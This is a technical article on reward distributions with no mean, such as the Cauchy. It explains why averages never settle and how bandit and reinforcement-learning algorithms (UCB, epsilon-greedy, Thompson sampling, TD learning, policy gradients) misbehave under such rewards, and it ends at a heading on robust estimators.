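# Heavy-tailed rewards and expected utility: what fails when a reward distribution has no mean

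## Rewards without a mean and why their averages never settle

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, ranks actions by their mean utility. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, similarly ranks them by their mean reward. Some probability distributions have no mean, so actions whose rewards follow them can't be ranked this way. These distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls off slowly, roughly like a power of its size. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, whose bell-shaped curve resembles the normal curve near the middle but falls much more slowly far from it.

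A *reward* is the number an agent receives after an action. Its *expectation*, or mean, is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability, or an integral if the rewards are continuous. A fair coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expectation of 5, although 5 is not a possible reward.

The simplest learning problem built on these ideas is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives rewards from its own unknown distribution. *Regret* is the expected reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives 1.0 on average and another gives 0.7, an agent that chooses the worse arm 100 times has a regret of 30. Regret is calculated from the difference between means, so it is undefined when an arm has no mean. Some researchers then compute the loss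 from the centres of the distributions instead, which is called *pseudo-regret*.

Decision theorists assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that an agent choosing between gambles with finitely many outcomes prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Money is usually not utility, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a student. Whether a reward is utility is a separate question from whether it has a mean.

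One reason to choose between arms by their mean reward is that over many plays, the average reward approaches the expectation, so the arm with the higher mean earns more in the long run. Another is that the theorems of expected-utility theory derive this rule from axioms about consistent preference. In their basic form, those theorems cover only finite gambles. An unbounded reward can fall outside them, and the long-run argument can fail for it too.

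### Four cases

The mean of a reward X is its expected gain minus its expected loss. If both are finite, so is the mean. If only the gain is infinite, the mean is plus infinity, and if only the loss is infinite, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the mean is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. *Means as Improper Integrals* (Gray and Vogt, 2019) makes these distinctions, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses "infinite-mean" whenever E|X|, the expected size of X regardless of sign, is infinite, which includes the undefined case. The difference matters to an agent that must choose between arms, because a mean of plus infinity ranks an arm above every arm with a finite mean, while an arm with an undefined mean cannot be ranked at all.

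The *tail index* is the power a in a tail probability P(|X| > t) that falls like 1/t^a, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. The Pareto distribution, the textbook power law, has a finite mean only if a is above 1 and a finite variance only if a is above 2.

| Case | Example | Average of n independent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | Normal distribution | Approaches the mean, with an error of order 1/√n |
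| Finite mean, infinite variance | Pareto, a = 1.5 | Approaches the mean, with an error of order 1/n^(1/3) |
| Infinite mean | St Petersburg game | Grows without limit |
| Undefined mean | Cauchy distribution | Has the same spread for every n |

Most statistical practice assumes finite variance, in which case a hundred times as much data cuts the typical error by a factor of ten. When the mean is finite but the variance is not, averages still converge, only more slowly. Berkes (2016) explains in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* that for a tail index a between 1 and 2, the error of a sum of n rewards grows like n^(1/a). The error of the average therefore shrinks like n^(1/a − 1). At a = 1.5, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a thousand times as much data. At a = 1.1, it takes a hundred billion times as much, so plain averaging is not a practical way to learn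 the mean, even though the mean exists.

### The St Petersburg game

Infinite means entered the theory of choice through a coin game. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version in a letter of 1713, Cramér simplified it in 1728, and Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in a 1738 paper in the journal of the St Petersburg academy. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The expectation is

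½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet three times out of four the player wins no more than $4, and few people would pay much to play. Every single payoff is finite; only their weighted sum is not. Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. That disposes of the game in dollars, but the puzzle returns as soon as the prizes are 2^n units of utility.

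William Feller proved that the total winnings from n games, divided by n log₂ n, tend to 1 in probability. The average win per game therefore grows roughly like log₂ n, to about 10 after a thousand games and about 20 after a million. Berkes recounts that the gap between the average and log₂ n stays random however long play continues, and that its distribution changes in a cycle as n moves from one power of two to the next. Gut, in *The weak law of large numbers and the St. Petersburg game*, points out that the game obeys a generalised law of large numbers in Feller's sense but no strong law. With probability 1, rare jackpots eventually push the total above any given multiple of n log₂ n.

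Averaging independent rewards can make a large payoff more likely. Suppose a reward pays 1/U, where U is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. This reward is Pareto with tail index 1, and its mean is infinite. One such reward exceeds 10 with probability 10%, but the average of two independent ones exceeds 10 with probability about 11.5%. The average is also more likely to exceed every other threshold above the minimum payoff of 1. *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) extends this result to a broad class of infinite-mean distributions. It cannot happen when the mean is finite, because one reward and the average of two then have the same mean. If the average were more likely to exceed some threshold and no less likely to exceed any other, its mean would be higher.

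### The Cauchy distribution

The standard Cauchy distribution has the density

f(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)).

It is symmetric about zero, which is therefore its median as well as its *centre*. Multiplying by a scale s and adding a constant c gives the general version, with centre c. Nothing exotic is necessary to produce one: the ratio of two independent standard normal variables is a standard Cauchy variable. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, credits Poisson with first analysing the curve as a probability distribution, in 1824, and calls the corresponding gamble the Agnesi game, after an old name for the curve. (The Pasadena game, a coin game that alternates gains with losses, has an undefined mean for a similar reason.)

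The expected gain is the integral of x f(x) over positive x. Up to a cut-off M it equals

ln(1 + M²) / (2π),

which grows without limit as M grows. Slowly, it must be said: at M = 1,000,000 it is only about 4.4. By symmetry the expected loss grows in just the same way, so both halves are infinite.

The halves mirror each other, so they cancel and give a mean of zero if the integral is cut off at −M and M. If it is cut off at −M and 2M instead, the result tends to (ln 2)/π, about 0.22, as M grows. With cut-offs at −M and kM, the limit is (ln k)/π, so a k of about 23 gives a "mean" of 1, and other choices of k give any other number. Gray and Vogt prove that the limit is independent of how the two cut-offs grow only when E|X| is finite. Choosing equal cut-offs is a defensible convention for some purposes, but it is not part of the ordinary definition of expectation.

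Chen and Wang report a result by Puccetti and colleagues that n standard Cauchy variables, if allowed to depend on one another, can have an average that equals a constant C with certainty, as long as |C| is at most ln(n − 1)/π. With n = 25, C can be 1, so 25 rewards that are each symmetric about zero can have an average that is always exactly 1. If each reward had a mean of zero, their average would also have a mean of zero and so could not always be 1.

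### Why averaging a million draws is no better than one

The proof that averaging leaves the distribution unchanged uses the *characteristic function* of a random variable, φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the square root of −1. It exists for every distribution because exp(itX) has absolute value 1 however large X is. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions.

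For the standard Cauchy distribution φ(t) = exp(−|t|). One can check this by going backwards: the inversion formula turns exp(−|t|) into (1/2π) × 2/(1 + x²), which is the Cauchy density. Now average n independent draws. Each enters the average as X/n, with characteristic function exp(−|t|/n), and multiplying n of these gives

[exp(−|t|/n)]^n = exp(−|t|).

That is the function the calculation started from. The average of n standard Cauchy draws is again standard Cauchy, for every n.

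The same calculation for a standard normal variable, whose characteristic function is exp(−t²/2), gives exp(−t²/(2n)) for the average of n draws. Squaring t leaves an n in the denominator, so the average narrows as n grows. When the exponent contains |t|^a instead, averaging multiplies the scale by n^(1/a − 1), which shrinks with n if a is above 1 and grows if a is below 1. Cauchy rewards have a = 1, so averaging leaves their scale unchanged. At a = ½, the average of 100 draws is a hundred times as spread out as one draw.

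Changing the weights does not help either. For any fixed non-negative weights, a weighted sum of standard Cauchy draws has the same distribution as one draw multiplied by the total weight, a well-known fact that *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025) restates. If the weights add up to 1, the sum is standard Cauchy, whether the weights favour recent rewards, old ones or neither.

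A standard Cauchy draw exceeds 10 in size with probability 1 − (2/π) arctan 10, or about 6.3%. The average of a million draws exceeds 10 in size with the same probability. That average is within 0.1 of the centre only about 6.3% of the time, and it is more than 1 from the centre half the time. By comparison, the average of a million standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.001.

None of this means that the data are uninformative. The *sample median*, the middle value once the draws are in order, homes in on the centre at the usual rate. To see why, count the draws that fall above the true centre. Their share of the sample is one half, give or take a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), as for heads in n coin tosses. To turn an error in the share into an error in position, divide by the density at the centre, which is 1/π. The sample median therefore has a standard deviation of about

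π / (2√n)

for large n: 0.16 at n = 100, and 0.016 at n = 10,000. Around 950 draws suffice to put it within 0.1 of the centre 95% of the time. A wild draw of 50,000 moves the median no further than a draw of 5 would, since only its rank counts. Of course, the median estimates the centre, and whether the centre is what an agent should care about is a matter the statistics cannot decide.

Even a small chance of a Cauchy reward leaves an arm without a mean. Suppose an arm pays standard normal rewards 99.9% of the time and standard Cauchy rewards otherwise. Its expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so its mean is undefined. But the spread of its long-run average is proportional to the share of Cauchy rewards. As the number of rewards n grows, the characteristic function of their average tends to exp(−0.001|t|), that of a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.001. The average never converges,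 but for large n it is within 0.01 of the centre about 94% of the time, which is close enough for many purposes. Whether a mean exists depends on the far tail, and the scale of that tail determines how much an agent would notice its absence.

### The strong law and the weak law

Two laws of large numbers show exactly how general the Cauchy failure is. Both apply to independent draws from one distribution.

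The *strong law* is about a single endless run of draws. The running average converges to a constant almost surely (that is, with probability 1) exactly when E|X| is finite, and the constant is then the mean. Most people remember the half that guarantees convergence. The other half matters more here, and Dewei Wang, in *STAT 811 Probability Theory II*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof of it. Write Sₙ for the total of the first n draws. Then the latest draw, divided by n, is

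Xₙ/n = Sₙ/n − ((n − 1)/n) × Sₙ₋₁/(n − 1).

If the running average converges to c, the right-hand side tends to c − c = 0, so the latest draw divided by n must also tend to 0. For independent draws, this requires the sum of P(|X| > n) over all n to be finite, which is true exactly when E|X| is finite.

For Cauchy draws, P(|X| > n) is close to 2/(πn). Because the sum of 1/n diverges, the nth draw exceeds n in absolute value infinitely often. A theorem of Feller's, included in lecture notes from HKUST (the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology), implies that when E|X| is infinite, the absolute value of the running average also exceeds every bound infinitely often.

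The *weak law* requires only that, for each large n taken separately, the average is probably close to some constant. The average can still land far from that constant occasionally, as long as this becomes rare as n grows. Kolmogorov found the exact condition in 1928, and Gray and Vogt state it in two parts. First, t P(|X| > t) must tend to 0 as t grows. Second, the mean of the rewards between −t and t, with everything outside counted as zero, must converge to a limit, which is the constant.

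The tail condition has a simple reading. Among n draws, the expected number larger than n in size is n P(|X| > n), and a draw of that size moves the average by about 1 or more. Unless this number goes to zero, the risk of such a jolt never goes away. For the Cauchy distribution

t P(|X| > t) = (2/π) × t arctan(1/t) → 2/π ≈ 0.64,

so the tail condition fails, and the weak law with it. In any large sample of n Cauchy draws, the chance that at least one is larger than n is about 47%, whether n is a thousand or a billion.

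An undefined mean always rules out the strong law of large numbers, but it does not always rule out the weak law. Wang works through a symmetric distribution with P(|X| > t) = e/(t ln t) for t ≥ e, a tail only slightly thinner than the Cauchy's. Its mean is undefined, and its running average does not converge almost surely. But t P(|X| > t) equals e/ln t, which tends to zero, so the average converges to 0 in probability. The convergence is extremely slow, since e/ln t is still about 0.2 at t = 1,000,000. Later proposals for extending expected utility make use of this difference between the laws through "weak expectations".

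### How one draw dominates a running average

These averages never settle because a few draws dominate the sum, as Paul Lévy noticed in 1935. In a sum of n independent symmetric draws with a tail index a below 2, the pth largest draw has a size of order (n/p)^(1/a), so the few largest draws are comparable in size to the whole sum. Berkes calls this the signature property of such sums. For Cauchy draws, a = 1 and the largest draws are of order n, n/2, n/3 and so on. Half the time, the largest of 10,000 standard Cauchy draws exceeds about 9,200 in size, which shifts the average by more than about 0.92. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is around 4 and shifts the average by only 0.0004.

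Suppose an agent has averaged 9,999 Cauchy rewards and its running average is 0.2. If the next reward is 50,000, the average jumps to 5.2. If the later rewards summed to zero, it would take another 510,000 of them to bring the average down to 0.1. But over that many draws, the agent should expect six or seven more rewards of at least 50,000 in absolute value, some positive and some negative, each causing another jump. A plot of the running average shows long quiet stretches broken by jumps. The quiet stretches grow longer as the number of draws increases, so the average looks more convincingly as if it has converged. Yet each tenfold increase in the number of draws brings, on average, about one and a half draws whose absolute value exceeds the number of draws so far.

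As Chen and Wang stress, any finite sample has a finite average and a finite variance, so an agent that computes them always gets ordinary-looking numbers. The warning sign is that these numbers do not stabilise as the sample grows, but the agent cannot see this during a quiet stretch, when no extreme rewards arrive.

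## What standard learning algorithms do with such rewards

Most learning algorithms keep a running average of the rewards from each action and favour the action with the highest average. They differ mainly in how they weight past rewards and how often they try other actions. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) notes that these algorithms typically assume light-tailed rewards, such as normal or bounded ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard bandit model, in which each action, or arm, has a fixed, unknown mean reward between 0 and 1. An arm with Cauchy-distributed rewards has no mean, but the algorithms don't check for one and run as usual.

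Suppose arm A pays Cauchy rewards with centre 1 and scale 1, and arm B pays Cauchy rewards with centre 0 and scale 1. Arm A is better by almost any standard, since it gives a higher chance of beating every threshold. An agent plays each arm n times and picks the one with the higher average. Both averages have scale 1 for every n, so the average for A minus the average for B is Cauchy with centre 1 and scale 2. The agent picks wrongly when this difference is negative, which has probability

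1/2 − arctan(1/2)/π ≈ 0.352.

With Cauchy rewards, the agent errs 35% of the time whether it has played each arm once or a million times. If the rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, it would err 24% of the time after one play of each arm, 1.3% after ten and less than once in a trillion after a hundred. The Cauchy data are enough to tell the arms apart, since an agent that compared sample medians would err only about once in 100,000 after a hundred plays of each.

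*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measures performance on such problems by pseudo-regret, so each play of B adds 1, the gap between the two centres, to the regret. An agent that commits to the arm with the higher average after its trial plays has an expected regret of 0.35 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that chooses by coin toss. A successful learning algorithm brings the regret per round towards zero.

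### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives the standard formula for rewards between 0 and 1. At round t, the estimate for an arm with n plays is

average + √(2 log t / n).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent plays the arm and grows slowly while the agent plays others. Its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded rewards. The inequality implies that the arm's average reward falls below its true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most 1/t⁴. The optimistic estimate therefore almost never drops below the true mean, and the agent eventually returns to a good arm whose early rewards were low. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes rewards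 between 0 and 1 in its regret guarantee for UCB.

With Cauchy rewards, more data shrinks the bonus but not the error in the average, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the centre. At n = 1,000 and t = 10,000, the bonus is 0.136. The average of 1,000 Cauchy rewards is further than that from the centre about 91% of the time, whereas the average of 1,000 standard normal rewards is that far off about twice in 100,000 trials. At n = 100,000 and t = 1,000,000, the Cauchy average misses 99% of the time. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that Hoeffding-type bounds do not apply to heavy-tailed rewards in general. It replaces the plain average with robust estimators, but these still require the reward distribution to have a mean.

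How UCB then goes wrong depends on whether the extreme reward is good or bad. Suppose B gives a reward of 50,000. Its average jumps and the agent plays it again and again, but each further play reduces the effect of that one reward on the average. If A's estimate stays near 1, the agent corrects this serious mistake by returning to A after roughly 50,000 plays of B.

A bad reward can do more lasting damage. Suppose A's first reward is −50 (the probability of one at least that bad is about 0.6%). The agent switches to B, whose average hovers around 0. A's estimate returns to 0 only when the bonus on a single play reaches 50, which happens when log t = 1,250, or after about 10^543 rounds. Realistically, the agent will return to A only if B's average falls below A's estimate. Around round one million, A's estimate is about −45, and each further tenfold increase in the number of rounds brings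 only about a 1.6% chance of a reward from B bad enough to drag its average below that.

Early bad luck can cause UCB to perform badly even when rewards are light-tailed. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret over T rounds grows as slowly as theory allows, in proportion to log T. They proved that the regret of such an algorithm has a heavy tail. The probability that it exceeds x falls roughly like 1/x, as for a Cauchy distribution cut off at a multiple of T. Large regret most often arises when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few plays and the algorithm then rarely returns to it. With the light-tailed rewards they assumed, the chance of regret proportional to T shrinks roughly like 1/T, whereas with Cauchy rewards the chance of a disastrous first draw doesn't depend on T.

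Fan and Glynn also examined a version of UCB designed for normal rewards of known variance. If the best arm's true variance is larger than the design assumes, expected regret can grow like a power of T, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the mismatch widens. An exponent of 1 would mean that the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate. Their theorem covers only finite variances, so it excludes Cauchy rewards, which are more extreme than any case it covers.

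Published simulations with Cauchy noise are rare. Dorn, Katrutsa and colleagues (2024), in *Fast UCB-Type Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits*, ran one with five arms, four centred on 0 and one on a value they varied from 0 to 10. Over 300 runs of 2,000 rounds each, plain UCB accumulated so much regret that they left it off the graph to keep the other curves readable. In their tests with normal noise, plain UCB had the lowest regret.

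### Epsilon-greedy and unintended risk aversion

Epsilon-greedy usually plays the arm with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the arm that currently looks worse still gets 5% of the plays, so the data on both arms keep growing. That is enough to find the better arm eventually when the rewards have finite means, but not when they are Cauchy. Suppose the agent computes its averages from the random plays alone, so that past rewards do not affect how many rewards enter each average. With Cauchy rewards, its greedy choice is then wrong 35% of the time however long it has played, and it loses about 0.37 per round. With normal rewards, the loss would fall to 0.05, all of it from the random plays.

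In ordinary epsilon-greedy the averages also include the greedy plays, which makes the effects of bad luck last longer than those of good luck. In its first 100 plays, A has about a 3% chance of giving a reward of −1,000 or worse at least once. Suppose it gives −1,000 on its hundredth play, after 99 rewards that averaged 1. A's average drops to about −9. Even if its later rewards averaged 1, it would need about 900 more plays to climb back to 0, which would take 18,000 rounds at one play in twenty rounds. If instead B gives +1,000 on its hundredth play, after 99 rewards that averaged 0, its average rises to 10. B also needs about 900 more plays to fall back to A's level of 1, but the agent now plays B 95% of the time, so the error lasts only about 950 rounds.

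Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this asymmetry makes epsilon-greedy risk-averse, although nobody designed it to be. In their simplest example, one arm always pays 0 and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both arms have mean zero, so a risk-neutral agent would have no preference. But if ε declines to zero slowly enough that epsilon-greedy never stops exploring, the probability that it plays the safe arm tends to 1.

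The proof tracks the running total of the risky arm's rewards. The agent plays the risky arm almost every round while this total is positive, so the total changes quickly and soon crosses zero. Once it is negative, the agent plays the arm only when exploring, so the total barely moves and is below zero in nearly all rounds. The resulting bias against the risky arm can outweigh a real advantage for a long time. In one simulation, the algorithm long favoured a certain 0 over a risky arm whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1.2, with a mean of 0.1.

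Haupt and Narayanan's theorem assumes thin-tailed rewards, but the mechanism does not depend on them. By the arcsine law, the share of plays after which a running total is positive has the same long-run distribution for every symmetric continuous reward, including the Cauchy. Epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 therefore favours a Cauchy arm centred on 0 over a certain 0 in only about 19% of rounds on average, and in about 7% with ε = 0.01. Expected utility does not rank these two arms, so the algorithm's ranking comes from how it samples them.

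In Haupt and Narayanan's setting, a large enough UCB-style bonus restores risk neutrality. This works because the sum of n thin-tailed rewards centred on 0 is typically of order √n, and the bonus, multiplied by n to put it on the same scale, is slightly larger. The sum of n Cauchy rewards is typically of order n, so the bonus is too small to offset it. If a Cauchy arm's average is −1 after 1,000 plays, UCB would not prefer it to a certain 0 again until about round 10^217. The average of 1,000 Cauchy rewards centred on 0 is −1 or lower a quarter of the time.

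### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each, and plays the arm with the highest draw. As data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the agent explores less. The common Gaussian version assumes normal rewards. If the assumed variance is 1 and there is little prior information, the distribution for an arm played n times is normal, centred on the arm's average observed reward, with standard deviation 1/√n.

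That width depends only on the number of plays. After 100 plays of A and 100 of B, each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the averages still vary as widely as single Cauchy rewards. In 87% of such samples, the two averages differ by more than 0.5, and the algorithm gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 or better that one arm is superior. In 30% of all samples, it favors the wrong arm at those odds. It will then hardly ever try the better arm, unless a run of bad rewards from the worse one changes the comparison.

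Dubey and Pentland (2019), in *Thompson Sampling on Symmetric α-Stable Bandits*, found related problems with less extreme rewards, which have a mean but infinite variance. They simulated 50 arms at tail indices of 1.8 and 1.3, with 100 runs of 5,000 rounds for each index. At 1.8, Gaussian Thompson sampling was competitive, although with many arms it often concentrated on a wrong one. Epsilon-greedy often settled on the wrong arm when the means were close together. At 1.3, their two versions of Thompson sampling for heavy-tailed rewards comfortably beat both algorithms. They excluded tail indices of 1 and below because their measure of regret needs a mean.

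The problem is that the algorithm's model of the rewards is wrong, though a wrong model does not always do harm. According to *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021), when the arms' means are very close together, only the means and variances of the rewards affect Gaussian Thompson sampling, so the rest of the distribution's shape hardly matters. Cauchy rewards have neither a mean nor a variance, so this result does not apply to them. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the behavior of two-arm Thompson sampling under a wrong model by the direction in which its beliefs drift. In some cases the beliefs settle on one of two limits by chance, in others they never settle, and regret vanishes only when learning reinforces the true ranking of the payoffs. With a Gaussian model and Cauchy rewards there may be no drift to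 classify, because each reward changes the log-odds between two candidate means by a constant plus an amount proportional to the reward, which makes the expected change undefined.

### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

In full reinforcement learning, an action also changes the agent's situation, or *state*. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the expected return from that state.

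Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimate of a state's value after each reward. It moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. Q-learning does the same for each state-action pair, and its target uses the action with the highest current estimate in the next state.

If γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts, and the estimate becomes a weighted average of past rewards with weights η, η(1 − η), η(1 − η)² and so on. These weights add up to 1, so with Cauchy rewards the estimate's error is Cauchy with scale 1, whatever the value of η. With standard normal rewards, the error has a standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)), which is 0.07 at η = 0.01 and 0.02 at η = 0.001, so a smaller η makes the estimate more accurate. With Cauchy rewards, a smaller η only makes large shifts in the estimate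 rarer and longer-lasting. At η = 0.01, a reward larger than 100 in size shifts the estimate by more than 1. Such a reward arrives about once every 157 updates, and half its effect fades within 69 updates. At η = 0.001, shifts that large are a tenth as frequent and last ten times as long.

Now suppose γ is positive and there is one state with the two actions A and B, both updated at every step. The discounted future adds the same amount to both targets, so it cancels when Q-learning compares the actions. The difference between the two estimates is then a difference between two weighted averages of rewards, which is Cauchy with centre 1 and scale 2, so Q-learning ranks the wrong action higher 35% of the time.

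Choosing the next action with the highest estimated value adds a bias of its own. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all centred on 0, and their estimates have independent standard Cauchy errors. The highest estimate exceeds 4.7 half the time, and Q-learning passes this overestimate back to every state that leads to this one. Normally distributed rewards also produce this bias, but with them a smaller step size reduces it.

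The published simulations of TD learning use rewards that have a mean, and it still performs poorly. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested it on a random process with 64 states, γ = 0.9 and Pareto noise with tail index 1.4. Even with small steps, averaged estimates and parameters confined to a fixed region, the error did not vanish and sometimes grew. A noticeable fraction of runs failed badly, but clipping the updates fixed these problems.

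In *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk*, Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020) tested TD learning with rewards drawn from different distributions. The share of runs that met their criterion for robust convergence was 67% with normal rewards, 42% with actual daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, and 1% with a heavier-tailed t-distribution. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) attributes this weakness to TD updates growing in proportion to the prediction error, and reports that a method based on quantiles did substantially better when the rewards had infinite variance.

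### A return without a value

A long horizon might seem to help, since the return adds up many rewards. With normal rewards it does. At γ = 0.9, always choosing an action with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives a return with mean 10 and standard deviation 2.3, because the independent errors partly cancel. For Cauchy rewards the scales simply add:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The return from always choosing A therefore has centre 10 and scale 10, and the return from always choosing B has centre 0 and scale 10. A return from A falls below a return from B 35% of the time, which is also how often a single reward from A falls below one from B. With normal rewards, the figure for returns would be 0.1%.

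These returns are finite with probability 1. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022) show in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the discounted sum converges from every starting state if and only if the expectation of log⁺|R| is finite in every situation that the agent keeps returning to. Here log⁺ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. For a standard Cauchy reward this expectation is about 0.58, so the condition holds. But the return is also Cauchy and has no mean, so the value function, which is defined as that mean, does not exist.

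Most of reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If one action's reward has no mean, its equation has an undefined term, and so does the equation of every state from which the agent might reach that action, however small the probability. Policy improvement, which switches each state to the action with the highest value, then has no defined values to compare. Q-learning still produces a table of finite numbers, but they do not approximate a correct table.

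*Distributional* methods learn the whole distribution of the return instead of its mean. For them the equation still holds in a different form, in which the return from a state has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Gerstenberg and colleagues proved that under their logarithmic condition this equation has exactly one solution, and that repeated updating converges to it from any starting guess. The usual proof requires finite means, so unlike theirs it doesn't cover the Cauchy. They also showed that if rewards have power-law tails, returns have them too, with the same tail index.

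A method that learns the whole distribution of returns still needs a rule for choosing actions, and many such methods choose by the mean. One common design stores the distribution as a histogram over a fixed range. A histogram always has a mean, but with Cauchy returns that mean depends on the range the designer chooses. For example, if the returns have centre 0 and scale 10, and values beyond the range go into the end bins, a range from −100 to 100 gives a mean of 0, while one from −100 to 200 gives about 2.2. Bossaerts and colleagues observed that outliers easily push estimates past the preset range, while a wider range describes the middle of the distribution less precisely. In their tests, the distributional method converged robustly in only 5% of runs with normal rewards and 1% with t-distributed ones, so it had difficulty even without heavy tails.

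### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without ranking actions, in the direction that most increases the expected return. That direction is an average, over states and actions, of the action's value multiplied by a factor that measures how the policy's parameters affect the action's probability. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021) warns that this average may not exist when the policy itself is heavy-tailed. Cauchy rewards cause the same failure through the action's value, leaving both the expected return and its gradient undefined.

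The software still computes a gradient estimate from each batch of data. Let the policy have one parameter, the log-odds of choosing A over B, and start from even odds. A play of A with reward R contributes R/2 to the estimate, and a play of B contributes −R/2. In a batch with equally many plays of each, the estimate is

(average reward from A − average reward from B) / 4.

This has a Cauchy distribution with centre ¼ and scale ½, so it points towards B 35% of the time, however large the batch. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward is a standard way to reduce noise, but it has no effect here because the baseline cancels out of the formula. *Actor-critic* methods use a learned value as the baseline. This value often comes from TD learning, in which case they have its problems as well.

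A single update can also end exploration. Suppose the agent updates after every play with a step size of 0.01, and B gives a reward of 2,000. The log-odds of choosing A fall by 10, and the probability of choosing A drops from one half to about 1 in 22,000. The agent then plays B almost exclusively, and each play of B barely changes the policy because the size of the update is proportional to the probability of choosing A. When A and B are equally likely to be chosen, a gain from B or a loss from A large enough to have this effect occurs about once in 6,300 plays.

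Many implementations divide the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation, which happens to cap the size of each step. It doesn't change the direction of the estimate, which is still wrong 35% of the time. But with the step size capped, the 65% of steps in the right direction can outweigh the others over many batches.

Developers of language models use policy gradients in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences between answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) treats this training as a contextual bandit, with prompts as contexts and possible responses as arms, and analyses heavy-tailed learned rewards. The stated goal is a policy with a higher expected reward than the original model's. If the learned reward had no mean under either policy, that goal would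 be undefined, although training would still produce an average reward for every batch.

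## Keeping the mean as the goal and estimating it more robustly

A reward distribution can be heavy-tailed and still have a mean. The agent can then keep the goal of finding the arm with the highest mean and change only how it estimates the means. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1, while arm B gives 2,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. B's median is 0 but its mean is 2. Over a million rounds, A gives 1 million in total and B gives about 2 million, give or take 63,000. An agent that chose by the typical reward, or dismissed every 2,000 as an outlier, would choose A and get about half as much reward, which is a good argument for keeping the mean as the goal. The estimator therefore has to limit how much one extreme reward can distort the estimate, without permanently ignoring extreme rewards.

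Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, worked out what this approach can guarantee. Instead of bounded rewards they assume that, for some number e between 0 and 1, every arm satisfies

E|X|^(1+e) ≤ u

with a finite u. (This e is a free parameter, not the base of natural logarithms.) At e = 1 the assumption amounts to finite variance. A Pareto reward with tail index 1.5 satisfies it for every e below 0.5. A Cauchy reward satisfies it for no e at all, since even E|X| is infinite.

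Under this assumption the sample average does converge to the mean, but now and then it is far off. Take a reward that pays 10,000 with probability 1 in 100 million and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 0.0001 and its mean square is only 1. A sample of 1,000 such rewards has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the jackpot, and then the average is 10. In general, a bound on the average's error that holds with probability 1 − δ has to grow like (1/δ)^(1/(1+e)). UCB needs a very small δ, because its estimates must hold for every arm, round after round. Bubeck and colleagues set δ to 1/t² in round t. The three estimators they put in place of the average have errors that depend only on the logarithm of 1/δ:

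error ≤ constant × v^(1/(1+e)) × (log(1/δ)/n)^(e/(1+e)).

Here n is the number of rewards and v is a bound on E|X − mean|^(1+e). The dependence on n is the same as for the plain average, so extra data still improve accuracy only slightly when e is small.

### The three estimators

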